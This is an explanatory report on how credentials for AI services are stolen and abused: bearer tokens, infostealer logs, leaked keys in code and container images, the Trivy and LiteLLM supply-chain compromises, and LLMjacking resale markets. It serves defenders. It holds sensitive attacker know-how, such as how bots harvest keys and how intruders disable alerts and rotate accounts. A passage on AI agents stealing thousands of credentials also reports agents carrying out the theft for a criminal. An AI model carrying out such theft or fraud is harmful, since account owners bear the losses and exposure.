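# Credential attacks on AI systems, and how multi-factor authentication and identity verification limit them

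## What counts as a credential for an AI system?

A credential is anything a computer system accepts as proof that a person or program may enter, such as a password, key, token or certificate. AI services use much the same credentials as banks and email providers. A person who chats with Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT logs in to an account through a website or app. A program reaches the same models through an application programming interface (API), which receives requests from software, and usually identifies itself with a long secret string called an API key. The companies' staff also have accounts, some of which give access to the machines that run the models.

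The model is only one part of what these credentials protect. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) surveys threats to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. It defines an LLM system as the software components that put a model to use, which can include a user interface, APIs, databases and modules that process input and output. Such systems have the weaknesses of ordinary software, including vulnerability to credential theft, as well as some of their own.

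### Identity, authentication and authorisation

Identity verification establishes who a person is, authentication checks whether someone is the same account holder as before, and authorisation determines what that account holder may do. A service can do one of these without doing the others.

Identity verification ties an account to a real person or organisation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the guidelines for federal agencies, calls it identity proofing. Under NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), an applicant gives a provider evidence that reliably identifies them. In NIST's *Digital Identity Model*, the provider usually collects the evidence, works out which unique person it identifies and checks that it is genuine. After these steps, the provider opens an account and registers a password, key or other means of login to it.

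According to Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025), in the login volume of *Digital Identity Guidelines*, authentication gives reasonable assurance only that whoever uses the service today is the person who used it before. That person's name may remain unknown, and NIST's *Introduction* to the guidelines allows anonymous and pseudonymous accounts wherever a service doesn't need a real-life identity. Temoshok and colleagues aim their protections at theft, and concede that very few technical controls can stop an account holder from willingly giving a secret to someone else.

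NIST's *Glossary* defines authorisation as a decision to grant access, which software typically makes by checking the requester's attributes. On Anthropic's developer site, for example, an administrator who invites a colleague assigns them a role. Holders of one role can create keys only for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while holders of the Developer role can create keys of any kind. A thief who takes over an account gets its permissions, so an administrator's login is more useful to them than a trainee's.

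Multi-factor authentication (MFA) checks whether the person logging in is the account holder. It requires at least two of three kinds of proof, which are something the user knows, something the user has, and a physical trait. NIST gives the example of a password and a PIN, which do not qualify together because the user knows both. MFA makes it harder to impersonate the account holder, but it does not establish who the account holder is.

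NIST's guidelines do not explicitly address machine logins or API access. This gap matters for AI because programs reach models through APIs.

### Bearer tokens and proof of possession

Most credentials that give access to an AI system work for anyone who holds them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) gives the standard definition of this property, which is that anyone in possession of a bearer token can use it in any way that any other holder can. The definition was written for OAuth, a system that lets an application act for a user without learning the user's password. Once the user approves, a server issues the application an access token, which the application sends with each request. The server checks only the token, so security depends on keeping it secret in storage and in transit.

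The alternative is proof of possession. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, describes a version for OAuth. The application makes a pair of mathematically linked keys, a private one that it keeps and a public one that anybody may see. When it requests a token, it signs a short proof with the private key, and the server ties the token to the public key. Every later request needs a new signature covering the web address, the time, a unique identifier and a digest of the token. The server refuses the request if the signature does not match.

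A thief who copies only the token then cannot use it, provided that the private key cannot leave the device. Malicious code running inside the victim's own application can still use the key to sign. Fett and colleagues leave that case out of scope because they see no feasible defence at this level except keeping such code out. For web logins, NIST's *Session Management* points to an emerging specification called device bound session credentials, under which the browser proves that it holds a key instead of showing a secret that anyone could copy.

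Cloud credentials can also give access to an AI system. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, offers access to Claude, and customers can sign their requests with the AWS credentials they already have. The secret key isn't sent with the request, so someone who intercepts the request can't steal the key. But AWS lets customers keep these credentials in a file on the computer or in environment variables (settings that a program reads when it starts), and anyone who copies them can sign requests as the owner.

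### The kinds of credential

| Credential | Who issues it | How long it lasts | Bearer token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | The user chooses it | Until somebody changes it | In effect yes, unless the service also demands a second factor |
| Emailed login link | The AI provider, by way of the user's mailbox | Usually minutes | Usually; Claude's link is partly tied to the device that requested it |
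| Session token | The website, right after login | Until logout, a spell of inactivity or an overall time limit | Usually |
| Refresh token | The server that issues access tokens | Often far longer than the session | Usually |
| API key | The AI provider, at the customer's request | For Claude, from hours to forever, as the customer chooses | Yes |
| Cloud access key or role | The cloud company | A key until somebody deletes it; a role's temporary credentials usually for hours | Not strictly, since it signs requests, but a copy works for anyone |
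| Recovery by email or phone | The service sends a link or code | The code for minutes, the route for as long as the address or number stays on the account | Yes, for whoever can read the message |

The refresh token is probably the least familiar of these. Access tokens tend to be short-lived, and the sample in Jones and Hardt's standard lasts one hour. The application uses the refresh token issued with it to get a new access token when the old one expires. A thief who has the refresh token can therefore keep getting new access tokens after a stolen one would have expired. NIST warns that both kinds of token may stay valid long after the session has ended and the user has left.

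OpenAI's *Authentication* says that its coding agent, Codex, renews its tokens during use, so an active session usually continues without another browser login. Codex can keep the tokens in a file on the user's computer, and OpenAI tells users to treat that file like a password. Anyone who stole the file could use it too. For certain automated jobs, OpenAI describes how a customer can create the file once on a trusted machine, move it to a server and let Codex keep renewing it there. Claude Code can instead issue a one-year login token for automated jobs, according to a third-party guide by Scripps AI Enablement.

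An earlier version of Anthropic's *Authentication* stated that the company's API keys had no expiry. Customers now choose a lifetime when they create a key. The current version lists presets of three hours, one day, seven days and 30 days, a custom duration, and "Never". Nobody can change a key's lifetime afterwards, but an organisation can set a maximum, which removes the "Never" option.

### From login to first prompt

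Claude accounts have no passwords of their own. Anthropic's *Log in to your Claude account* lists two ways to log in, with a Google account or with an emailed link. The example below uses a Google account, and its middle steps follow the general pattern that NIST describes for logins through an outside company.

1. A Google window opens and the user types a Google password. If the user has MFA switched on at Google, Google asks for the second proof now. Google then starts a session of its own and leaves a session token in the browser, which is the first new secret.
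2. Google sends Claude's website an assertion, a statement that this user has logged in. This is the second new secret.
3. Claude's website accepts the assertion, starts its own session and gives the browser another session token. The token normally sits in a cookie, a small piece of text that the browser stores and sends back with each request. This is the third.
4. The user types a prompt. The browser attaches the cookie, and the server answers.

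Google asks for MFA once, in the first step. Anthropic's login instructions don't include a separate second factor for Claude. Every later step relies on secrets that the two websites created after Google's check, so a copied session token can take the place of the whole login. An older edition of NIST's *Session Management* states that session secrets are only a single factor, even where the login required two.

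NIST tries to limit this by requiring the website to generate the secret with an approved random source, make it at least 64 bits long and stop accepting it after set time limits. The two sessions in the example also end separately, so logging out of Google does not by itself close the Claude session. If the Claude session expires while the Google one is still open, Google may be able to confirm the user's identity again without asking them for anything.

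When a user logs in through an emailed link, whether MFA protects the login depends on how the mailbox is secured. A user whose mail is already open on their phone may reach the first prompt without having given a second factor that day. The new secrets are the link, the session token and sometimes a verification code. The code appears when the user opens the link on a different device from the one that requested it, and the user has to type it on the original device.

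The link and that code both show only that the user can read the mailbox, so the code is not a separate second factor. It stops a stranger who has only the link, but a stranger who can read the mailbox can request a new link and effectively control the account. The mailbox is also a recovery route. Anthropic explains that a user who logs out of all devices at once gets back in through Google or another emailed link.

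### From key creation to first model call

A program's path starts with a person.

1. A developer logs in to the Claude Console, the website where customers create API keys. Anthropic's *Log in to your Console account* treats it as a separate account from the one for chatting, with the same two routes plus single sign-on, in which one company account opens many applications. Any MFA that Google, the mail provider or the employer demands comes here. The new secret is a session token for the Console.
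2. The developer creates a key, picks its expiry and links it either to themselves or to a service account, which represents a program. The new secret is the API key.
3. The developer puts the key where the program can read it, ideally in a secrets manager, a vault for such strings. There is now a stored copy to protect.
4. The program sends its first request with the key in the header. Anthropic's server checks the key and the model replies.

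The MFA check happens before the key exists and isn't repeated at the last step or at any later call. A key whose expiry is set to "Never" can keep working for years. Anthropic's newer keys stop working when the person or service account behind them leaves the organisation, but its older workspace keys don't belong to anyone and keep working after their creator has left.

OpenAI's API similarly accepts bearer credentials and counts usage against the customer's organisation, according to OpenAI's *API Overview*. OpenAI shows the full key only once, at creation. A revoked key stops working within a few seconds, but somebody first has to notice that it has leaked. OpenAI also issues tokens that carry a particular ChatGPT user's identity into automated jobs. OpenAI's *Access tokens* recommends them for runs where no user signs in through a browser.

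Both companies also support workload identity, in which a program proves where it is running and receives a short-lived token instead of storing a key. According to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, these tokens expire in minutes, whereas stored keys never expire. They are still bearer tokens, so anyone who steals one can use it until it expires.

### What a thief is after

The customer's account is valuable for what the customer has put into it, including conversations, uploaded files, and personal and billing details. Moia and colleagues mention a ChatGPT software fault that shows some of what such an account holds. The fault, which was unrelated to stolen logins, exposed active users' names, email addresses, payment addresses and card details.

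Paid model access is worth money to a thief, who can run models or sell the use of them on somebody else's bill. OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many different models, warns that a thief with a leaked key that has no credit limit can spend the customer's entire balance, including automatic top-ups. OpenAI warns that an exposed key may compromise certain account data as well as run up charges, so access to models is not always separate from access to the customer's account.

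The provider's own systems are the most valuable target because they hold the model weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds to its input. The weights are stored in files and are the product of all the money and computing time spent on training. Someone who copies those files and has enough hardware can run the model without an account and without paying the provider, and the provider can't monitor or stop them.

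Providers also hold the keys they use to sign login tokens. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) wrote *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a draft NIST report, in response to recent incidents at major cloud companies in which attackers stole, altered or forged such tokens. They make the cloud company responsible for issuing and signing tokens, and customers responsible for protecting their own application secrets and enforcing strong login. A thief with the signing key could make valid tokens even for customers who had met these responsibilities, and so bypass their MFA.

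## How are the credentials stolen?

Attackers can steal stored credentials without intercepting a login. Browsers store session tokens, programs store API keys, and the automated systems that build software store keys for almost everything they connect to. Most of these secrets are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. Attackers get copies by infecting computers, collecting keys that developers publish by mistake, reading the settings files of AI tools, and hiding malware in software that other people install.

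### Infostealers

An infostealer is malware that copies saved passwords, session tokens and keys from an infected computer. Okta, a company that sells login software, describes a victim in Israel who got an infostealer called Remus from a tampered copy of a strategy game. Infostealer operators bundle the stolen data into "logs" and sell them on criminal forums and messaging channels. Some buyers use software that searches the logs specifically for AI accounts.

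If an account has MFA, a session token is more useful to a thief than a password. Websites can stop scripts on a web page from reading a cookie, but malware on the computer can still copy it. Google introduced extra encryption for sensitive browser data in 2024, but infostealer developers quickly found ways around it.

Okta examined a batch of logs released for free on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026. The batch held 7 gigabytes of data from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries, with one folder per machine. Okta searched it using text patterns for login tokens and TruffleHog, an open-source program that scans for secrets. Okta then counted the unique tokens and how many were still unexpired on the day of release. *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (The Hacker News, 2026) covered the results on 9 September. The percentages below are calculated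 from Okta's counts.

| Service | Unique tokens | Unexpired on 2 August | Share unexpired | Machines | Share of all machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 94% | 4,144 | 70.6% |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 71% | 1,753 | 29.9% |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 29% | 404 | 6.9% |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 73% | 245 | 4.2% |
| Gamma | 160 | 131 | 82% | 154 | 2.6% |
| Notion | 90 | 79 | 88% | 86 | 1.5% |
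| Character.ai | 38 | 31 | 82% | 34 | 0.6% |
| Cursor | 32 | 16 | 50% | 26 | 0.4% |
| Poe | 28 | 25 | 89% | 26 | 0.4% |
| Pika AI | 20 | 17 | 85% | 20 | 0.3% |

The Google, Microsoft and Amazon rows are poor measures of AI use, because each company has one login for all its services. Someone whose Google token is in the batch may have used only Gmail. Okta's conclusion that most of the infected machines held AI-related session tokens seems to depend on counting all of Google's tokens. Anthropic's row is easier to interpret. Its tokens turned up on about 7% of the machines, and about 29% of those tokens had not expired, the lowest share in the table. Okta doesn't explain why that share is the lowest.

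OpenAI isn't in the table. Okta found most of OpenAI's tokens in a separate search for JSON web tokens (JWTs), which are signed tokens that contain the holder's permissions, and JWEs, the encrypted version. The search found 555 JWTs that probably belonged to AI services and 2,937 login-related JWEs, most of them OpenAI's. A thief can't read an encrypted token but may be able to get in by sending it to the website unchanged. On the day of release, 1,843 JWTs and JWEs had not expired. Okta does not break that number down by service, so it is unclear how many ChatGPT accounts are at risk.

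Expired JWTs can also help a thief. Of the 44,791 JWTs of all kinds in the batch, 17.7% contained a name, phone number, email address or similar detail in readable form. A phisher can learn from such a token who the victim is and which service they use.

TruffleHog found only 24 API keys that were still valid, for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter, so at most one machine in about 245 had one. Perhaps few of the victims were developers, who are most likely to have an API key on their computer.

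The free batch shows that anyone who downloaded it could get unexpired AI login tokens, but one batch can't show how common these thefts are. Sellers give some logs away to attract subscribers and may well keep the freshest or most valuable ones for paying customers. The 7% is a share of infected computers, not the chance that a Claude user will lose a token. An unexpired token may not work, because the user may have logged out or the service may have cancelled it. The batch also doesn't record whether anyone used the tokens.

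### Keys that developers publish

Developers often write a key into their code, or into a file beside it, and then make the whole project public. GitGuardian, a company that scans for such mistakes, counted 23.8 million secrets in code added to public projects on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, in 2024. This was 25% more than the year before. It found at least one secret in 4.61% of the 69.6 million public repositories (project folders) it scanned. These figures cover secrets of every kind, including those for AI services. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions that they are a vendor's measurement and not a census, because the total depends on what the scanner recognises and how it treats duplicates. Some of the secrets may also have stopped working by the time GitGuardian found them.

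Credentials also commonly leak through container images, which package software with everything needed to run it. Developers share millions of these images on public registries such as Docker Hub. According to Techzine, credentials get into an image when a developer accidentally copies in a settings file that contains them, or writes a key directly into the code or the build instructions.

AI keys have become a large part of the secrets researchers find in container images. *Secrets Revealed in Container Images*, an earlier survey of 337,171 Docker Hub images and 8,076 private registries, found secrets in 8.5% of images. These included 52,107 private keys but only 3,158 API secrets of any kind. The security company Flare later found almost 4,000 keys for AI models in a single month of scanning. Its report, *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk*,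 lists them as the most frequently leaked credentials in more than 10,000 affected images. The two teams used different methods, so their counts cannot be used to calculate a growth rate.

Binarly's *Containers Don't Keep Secrets* (2026) used a stricter count that included only credentials confirmed to work. It found 199 in Docker Hub images, and 81 of them (about 41%) were for AI services: 54 for OpenAI, 23 for Hugging Face (a site that hosts AI models) and four for Anthropic. Binarly usually couldn't determine a credential's owner or its full permissions.

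The number of sightings of exposed API keys can be much larger than the number of keys. Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys* describes a tool that searches public web pages and reports exposed keys to the provider. By September 2025, the tool had recorded 4,700 sightings of OpenAI keys, but only 103 different keys.

AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks by itself, can publish keys too. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) examines Moltbook, a public social site for agents, and reports that 101 agents posted 572 strings in the format of an API key. At least one looked like an Anthropic key. The search only matched patterns, so some of the strings could be fakes or placeholders.

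Deleting a published key does not disable it. Flare found that developers often removed a leaked secret from the image, but that 75% failed to revoke or replace it. In August 2026 Truffle Security reported more than 9,300 leaked AWS keys that were still active, some of which had first surfaced in 2022 (Muncaster, 2026, *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys*). Of the credentials tested, 88% still worked, and 768 keys gave full control of an account (Constantin, 2026, *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work*). A thief with that control might be able to run AI models through AWS at the account owner's expense.

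### How quickly attackers find a published key

Markovic (2026), in *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds*, describes an experiment by Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University. Over four months they published 300 copies of the image for nginx, a common web server program, on eight public registries. Each copy contained decoy AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic keys. They did not advertise the images.

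The first 100 images went to Docker Hub. Attackers first used an AWS key 7.86 seconds after its image went online, and the median time was 51 seconds. They had used 93% of the AWS keys within five minutes and all of them within 15. Docker Hub's download counter lags by five to six minutes, so an owner watching it would usually have learned of the first download after the theft. Over the whole experiment, the AWS keys were used for more than 140,000 calls from over 5,000 internet addresses.

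The bots apparently don't run the software. Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis hid alarms in the images that would go off if someone started one. None went off in the first round, and only three did in the second, which used 200 images. The researchers think the bots watch for new images, use the build history to guess which parts contain credentials, download only those parts and search the text. The process takes a few seconds.

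Almost every bot first sent AWS a request to identify the key's owner, a harmless way to test whether a key works. About half of the internet addresses were used for nothing else. The AI keys followed a slower pattern. OpenAI keys were used in short bursts after each image appeared, then little or not at all for weeks. About a month after the last image went up, one key received 143 requests in less than 24 hours, which used more than 18 million tokens of input (the pieces of text that a model reads) and emptied the account. That averages about 126,000 tokens per request, roughly the length of a novel. Someone drained the Claude keys in a single day, after the researchers updated the images on day eight.

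The researchers speculate that thieves resell keys they have checked, and that the keys go unused for weeks while the thieves look for a buyer. The timing fits, although the researchers did not observe a sale. Either way, a thief may already have a leaked AI key that nobody seems to be using.

Permissions separated the drained keys from the untouched ones. In the second round, the researchers restricted what some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys could do, and none of those keys received a request that would have consumed tokens. The bots' operators evidently check what a key allows before spending effort on it. On Docker Hub, images whose names hinted at sensitive systems also drew more than twice as many downloads each as images with bland names.

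### Configuration files and logs

Infostealer malware can also take a key that its owner has never published. AI coding tools and agents need a credential to call a model, and the quickest way to supply one is to paste an API key into a settings file or an environment variable. Okta reports that newer infostealers search for keys in Anthropic's and OpenAI's formats and check the places where well-known AI tools keep their settings. The file where Codex stores its token would be a similar target.

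Logs can accidentally contain readable keys. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets a company send requests to many AI providers, so it handles the keys for all of them. In a March incident report, LiteLLM (2026) disclosed a fault in how it recorded the results of customers' own safety filters. If a filter returned the whole request, LiteLLM could copy the request's API key into spending logs and monitoring records. Administrators and staff with access to the monitoring system could then read the key.

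Attackers can sometimes steal a key even when it is kept away from the agent. Docker Sandboxes runs AI coding agents in an isolated environment and adds the developer's key to approved requests. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) explains that the software recorded which web addresses a developer had approved for an add-on, but did not check them again on later runs. An attacker who got a malicious update into the add-on could redirect requests to their own server, and Docker would send the key there without asking the developer. Its security logs would not show that the key had been sent. The flaw affected keys for 13 services, including OpenAI and Anthropic, until Docker fixed it on 30 November 2026.

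### Poisoned software packages

Most software includes packages that outside developers write and update. An attacker who can publish a new version of a trusted package can run code on every machine that installs it. Those machines often hold keys for publishing other packages, so theft from one project can lead to theft from the next. The compromise of LiteLLM in March 2026 was part of a chain of such thefts that began with a security tool.

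1. In late February attackers exploited a configuration mistake in the build system of Trivy, a free program that scans software for security flaws, and took a privileged access token. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) gives this account of its own product.
2. On 1 March the Trivy team disclosed the break-in and replaced its credentials, but missed some. The attackers kept their access.
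3. On 19 March they published a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on the component that runs Trivy inside other projects' build systems. Projects that relied on those labels ran the new code without having changed anything. The malware collected secrets first and then let the normal scan run, so the output looked right.
4. Over the next four days the attackers used stolen credentials to spread malware to dozens of JavaScript packages and to tools from another security company, Checkmarx, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026).
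5. LiteLLM used Trivy in its own build system. On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of packages for the Python programming language. The malware in version 1.82.7 ran when a program used LiteLLM's gateway module. In version 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM.
6. On each machine the malware gathered cloud credentials, database passwords, environment variables and other secrets. It encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. It then installed a program that could fetch further malware, and tried to spread to connected machines.
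7. Researchers at the company FutureSearch noticed at 11:48 UTC, because a fault in the malware had crashed one of their systems. One of them, Callum McMahon, used Claude to help confirm the attack and reported it to PyPI, as Willison (2026) recounts. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* adds that the attackers flooded the public discussion of the problem with spam and used hijacked maintainer accounts to close it. PyPI then blocked further downloads.

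Accounts of the damage differ. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malicious versions were online for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. Willison (2026) cites an analysis by Daniel Hnyk, who counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's duration is more plausible, since PyPI carried out the block itself and a 40-minute window would have closed before FutureSearch noticed anything. Neither download count measures the number of victims, because one build system can download the same package many times, and some people who installed version 1.82.7 may never have run the affected part.

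The attack spread quickly because many projects install the newest version of a package automatically. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations did so. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed versions containing the malware. People who used LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because that image specified exact versions.

PyPI has required MFA since the start of 2024 for anyone who publishes packages, but this did not prevent the theft. PyPI traces the malicious uploads to an exposed API token, which works without a new login.

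LiteLLM strengthened its defences but was compromised again in October, this time through a leaked key. A configuration file that somebody put in a public GitHub repository on 27 May contained the master key to LiteLLM's platform for running AI agents. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that on 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token with the full powers of the organisation's owner. The attacker then used that token to steal tokens from two engineers.

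On 21 October, the attacker used one engineer's stolen bearer token to start a release and the other's to approve it. LiteLLM's own system then built, signed and published a malicious version. A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, which would have been harder for a remote attacker to obtain. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to let any two engineers approve a release, so that it could publish more often.

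The malware used in the Trivy attack contained the name of TeamPCP, a known criminal group. Aqua Security says the label is plausible but could be false. Google attributes the March attack on LiteLLM to the same group. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the group as using AI software to get into companies' wider networks. The group has since published altered copies of programs that connect AI models to outside tools. Its credential stealer, Dustmaker, hides files in the project folders of AI coding assistants, where developers are unlikely to notice them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that the group collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals.

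### AI agents that search for secrets

Attackers have also begun to use AI to search for credentials. In September 2026 Google said that a suspected criminal, apparently after money, had used a team of AI agents to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then built the agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. While scanning for credentials, the agents fixed their own technical problems and changed internet addresses without a human operator. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own addresses.

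According to Infosecurity Magazine, the six hours covered planning, building and running the system, but not the original break-in. Google also reported that it had not yet seen an attack on a real target that was autonomous from first entry to finish.

The Stony Brook experiment suggests that bots following a fixed routine could find keys in public images in seconds, so attackers don't need AI agents for this. Agents are probably more useful inside a company's network, where every system is arranged differently and a fixed routine would often fail. They can do work there that would otherwise take a skilled person's time, which may let a criminal attack more organisations at once.

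Attackers have also automated the management of large numbers of stolen credentials. Google found a server running a system called Recon, designed for AI agents to harvest credentials. Shortly afterwards, the server began showing a working dashboard that let its operators sort and test more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services.

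## What do attackers do with stolen access to a model?

Attackers can use stolen access to an AI model themselves or resell it, while the credential's owner gets the bill. The cloud security company Sysdig named this LLMjacking in May 2024, after cryptojacking, in which criminals secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Sysdig's definition also covers the use of model servers left open to the internet, which require no credential.

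Wiz, a Google-owned cloud security company, describes an early case. The attackers broke in through a known flaw in a website's software, copied the owner's cloud credentials and tried to reach Anthropic's Claude models. They managed several stolen accounts through a reverse proxy, a server that adds a stolen credential to each request and forwards the request to the model. This let the operator sell access without revealing the credentials to buyers.

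Criminals have since started to specialise in different parts of this work. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026) draws on cases that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, handled during the year. The victims were in finance, retail, technology and transport, across North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region.

### From stolen credential to running model

Attackers first test whether a stolen credential works. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) describes a group in Google's report that collected companies' AI keys from public GitHub projects and tested each one by requesting a tiny answer. The victim's detection tools missed these tests. Wiz found some attackers using a script that checked stolen credentials against several AI services and listed their permissions without querying any model.

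Attackers can start testing a stolen credential within seconds. According to *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026), machines posing as AI companies' web crawlers took 53 decoy AWS credentials over six days in late August and early September. Within ten seconds of each theft, the thief tried the credential on the cheapest model in Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. The choice of an AI service suggests that this thief wanted AI access from the start.

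The next step is to get a valuable model running. Early attackers used only models that the victim had already enabled. Later in 2024, attackers began enabling models themselves, according to CyberInsider's report on Sysdig's follow-up research. Sysdig estimated that an attack using Claude 3 Opus, a leading model at the time, could cost a victim more than $100,000 a day.

Several victims in Google's report had never activated the AI service the attackers used. The attackers used stolen cloud keys to turn on Bedrock or Google's Gemini API and ran up charges within minutes or hours. A company that doesn't use AI can still get a large AI bill if its cloud account lets someone enable the service. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that one attacker also signed victims up to pay-as-you-go agreements and chose premium models.

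Attackers may also disable the controls that would reveal them, so a victim might learn of the theft only from the invoice. According to Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, an attacker with a developer's privileged account can create new API keys, remove billing limits, and turn off usage alerts and logs.

Creating more accounts and keys helps a thief keep access and get around usage limits. A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 got in with a misconfigured key for a service account, gave itself access to an AI API and tried to create more keys. It quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges. Another attacker created service accounts and deleted them soon afterwards to get around limits on how fast one account can use a model, a method Google calls "burn and rotate". The attacker also checked the victim's billing page to see how much the usage was costing.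 Victims need to look for every account and key the intruder added, because revoking the original credential may leave the others working.

Attackers can gain broader access by exploiting the software that connects a company to its models. Duggan (2026) notes in *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* that attackers used a flaw in LiteLLM, the gateway described in the previous section, to turn ordinary keys into administrator keys.

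Some thieves use the model themselves. TechRadar describes an attacker who set up AI agents in a victim's account and offered several companies' models under one invented brand, D1337-KAIROS. The same attacker installed a backdoor, a program that maintains access to a system. It used a model to work out how to carry out its instructions, then ran the resulting commands.

### The resale market

Google found that some criminals concentrate on breaking in while others make money from the access through resale services, which Google calls "LLM mixers". A mixer pools stolen credentials, measures each customer's usage and hides where the requests come from. In one investigation, Google saw two separate groups working together, which suggests that a thief no longer needs to find customers.

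The best-known mixer in the report is Jet Night, which advertises unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month. Duggan says a legitimate equivalent usually costs $100 to $250. Google believes Jet Night is profitable only because it runs on stolen keys. Heaton (2026) reports in *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key* that Jet Night has announced outages on its public channel, and that Google thinks these happen when victims notice the theft and revoke their keys.

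Unit 42 calls similar services "transfer stations". Sellers advertise many of them on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao, and a large number run on the same few open-source programs. Many customers are developers looking for a lower price. Others probably want models they can't buy where they live. In *Inside the underground market for AI access*, Kirk (2026) considers it highly probable that people in China use illicit access to get around regional restrictions on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Unit 42 also warns that states could use transfer stations to train their own models on the answers of better ones.

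Stolen keys can reach this market quickly. In cases Unit 42 handled, attackers had connected exposed credentials to a transfer station within minutes. Thieves therefore don't always have to wait weeks for a buyer, although the Stony Brook researchers suspected that some did.

A low price doesn't prove that a service runs on stolen keys. Kirk found sellers offering discounts of 70% to 90%, but some relied on fake sign-ups and free credits. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identified 513 open-source projects that repackage free access to AI services, 93% of which began in 2026. Nobody seems to have measured what share of the cheap access comes from theft.

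Customers of transfer stations also take risks. Unit 42 warns that a station may send their prompts to a worse model than the one they paid for. Its operator can also read the prompts and search them for sensitive data, which could make the customers victims too.

Criminals have built a similar supply chain around AI servers that they can use without stolen credentials. Techzine describes Operation Bizarre Bazaar, a campaign that the security company Pillar Security discovered between December 2025 and January 2026. Three linked actors found exposed AI systems, checked that they worked and sold access to them. The targets included model servers and servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Pillar recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day, but these were all on its own decoys, so the number of real victims is unknown.

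### What the stolen usage costs

*LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Google figures showing that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and that the total reached $1 million at some organisations before they cut off access.

Reports on Jet Night also describe more than 500,000 model calls made with stolen keys in under eight hours, and a bill of nearly $1 million for one victim. Duggan presents these as parts of the same case, but *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) gives them separately. They probably involve the same victim, but the whole bill is unlikely to have built up in those eight hours, because Google could then have reported a loss of nearly $1 million in a day, a far more striking figure than $100,000.

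The attacker averaged at least 17 calls a second over the eight hours. By comparison, Sysdig counted about 85,000 calls, or roughly one a second, on 11 July 2024, one of the busiest days it recorded that year.

The cost per call is much less certain. Dividing $1 million by 500,000 calls gives $2, which is probably too high because the bill may cover many more calls. Unit 42 reports that transfer stations can make tens of millions of calls a day and generate hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees, which suggests roughly one cent per call. The table shows what 500,000 calls would cost under three assumptions, and how many $60 monthly subscriptions would pay for them.

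| Assumed total for 500,000 calls | Cost per call | Calls that $60 would cover | Subscriptions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million, the whole Jet Night bill | $2.00 | 30 | 16,667 |
| $100,000, Google's one-day figure | $0.20 | 300 | 1,667 |
| $5,000, from Unit 42's rough rate | $0.01 | 6,000 | 84 |

Long requests can cost far more than a cent. The requests that emptied an OpenAI account in the Stony Brook experiment averaged about 126,000 tokens. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, each would cost 63 cents, not counting the model's output. Coding agents often send long files with their requests, so the middle row may be realistic for customers who use coding agents heavily.

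The cost per call also determines how long the attack must have lasted. At 20 cents a call, an attacker making 17 calls a second continuously would run up $1 million in costs in a little over three days. At one cent, it would take more than two months.

The size of the bill supports Google's view of Jet Night, whatever each call cost. Jet Night would need almost 16,700 monthly subscriptions to cover $1 million of usage. Kirk found that Poison Claude, a reseller that relies on free credits, had nearly 900 active users. With that many customers, Jet Night would earn about $54,000 a month, roughly 5% of what this one victim owed and too little to buy the usage at the normal price and stay in business.

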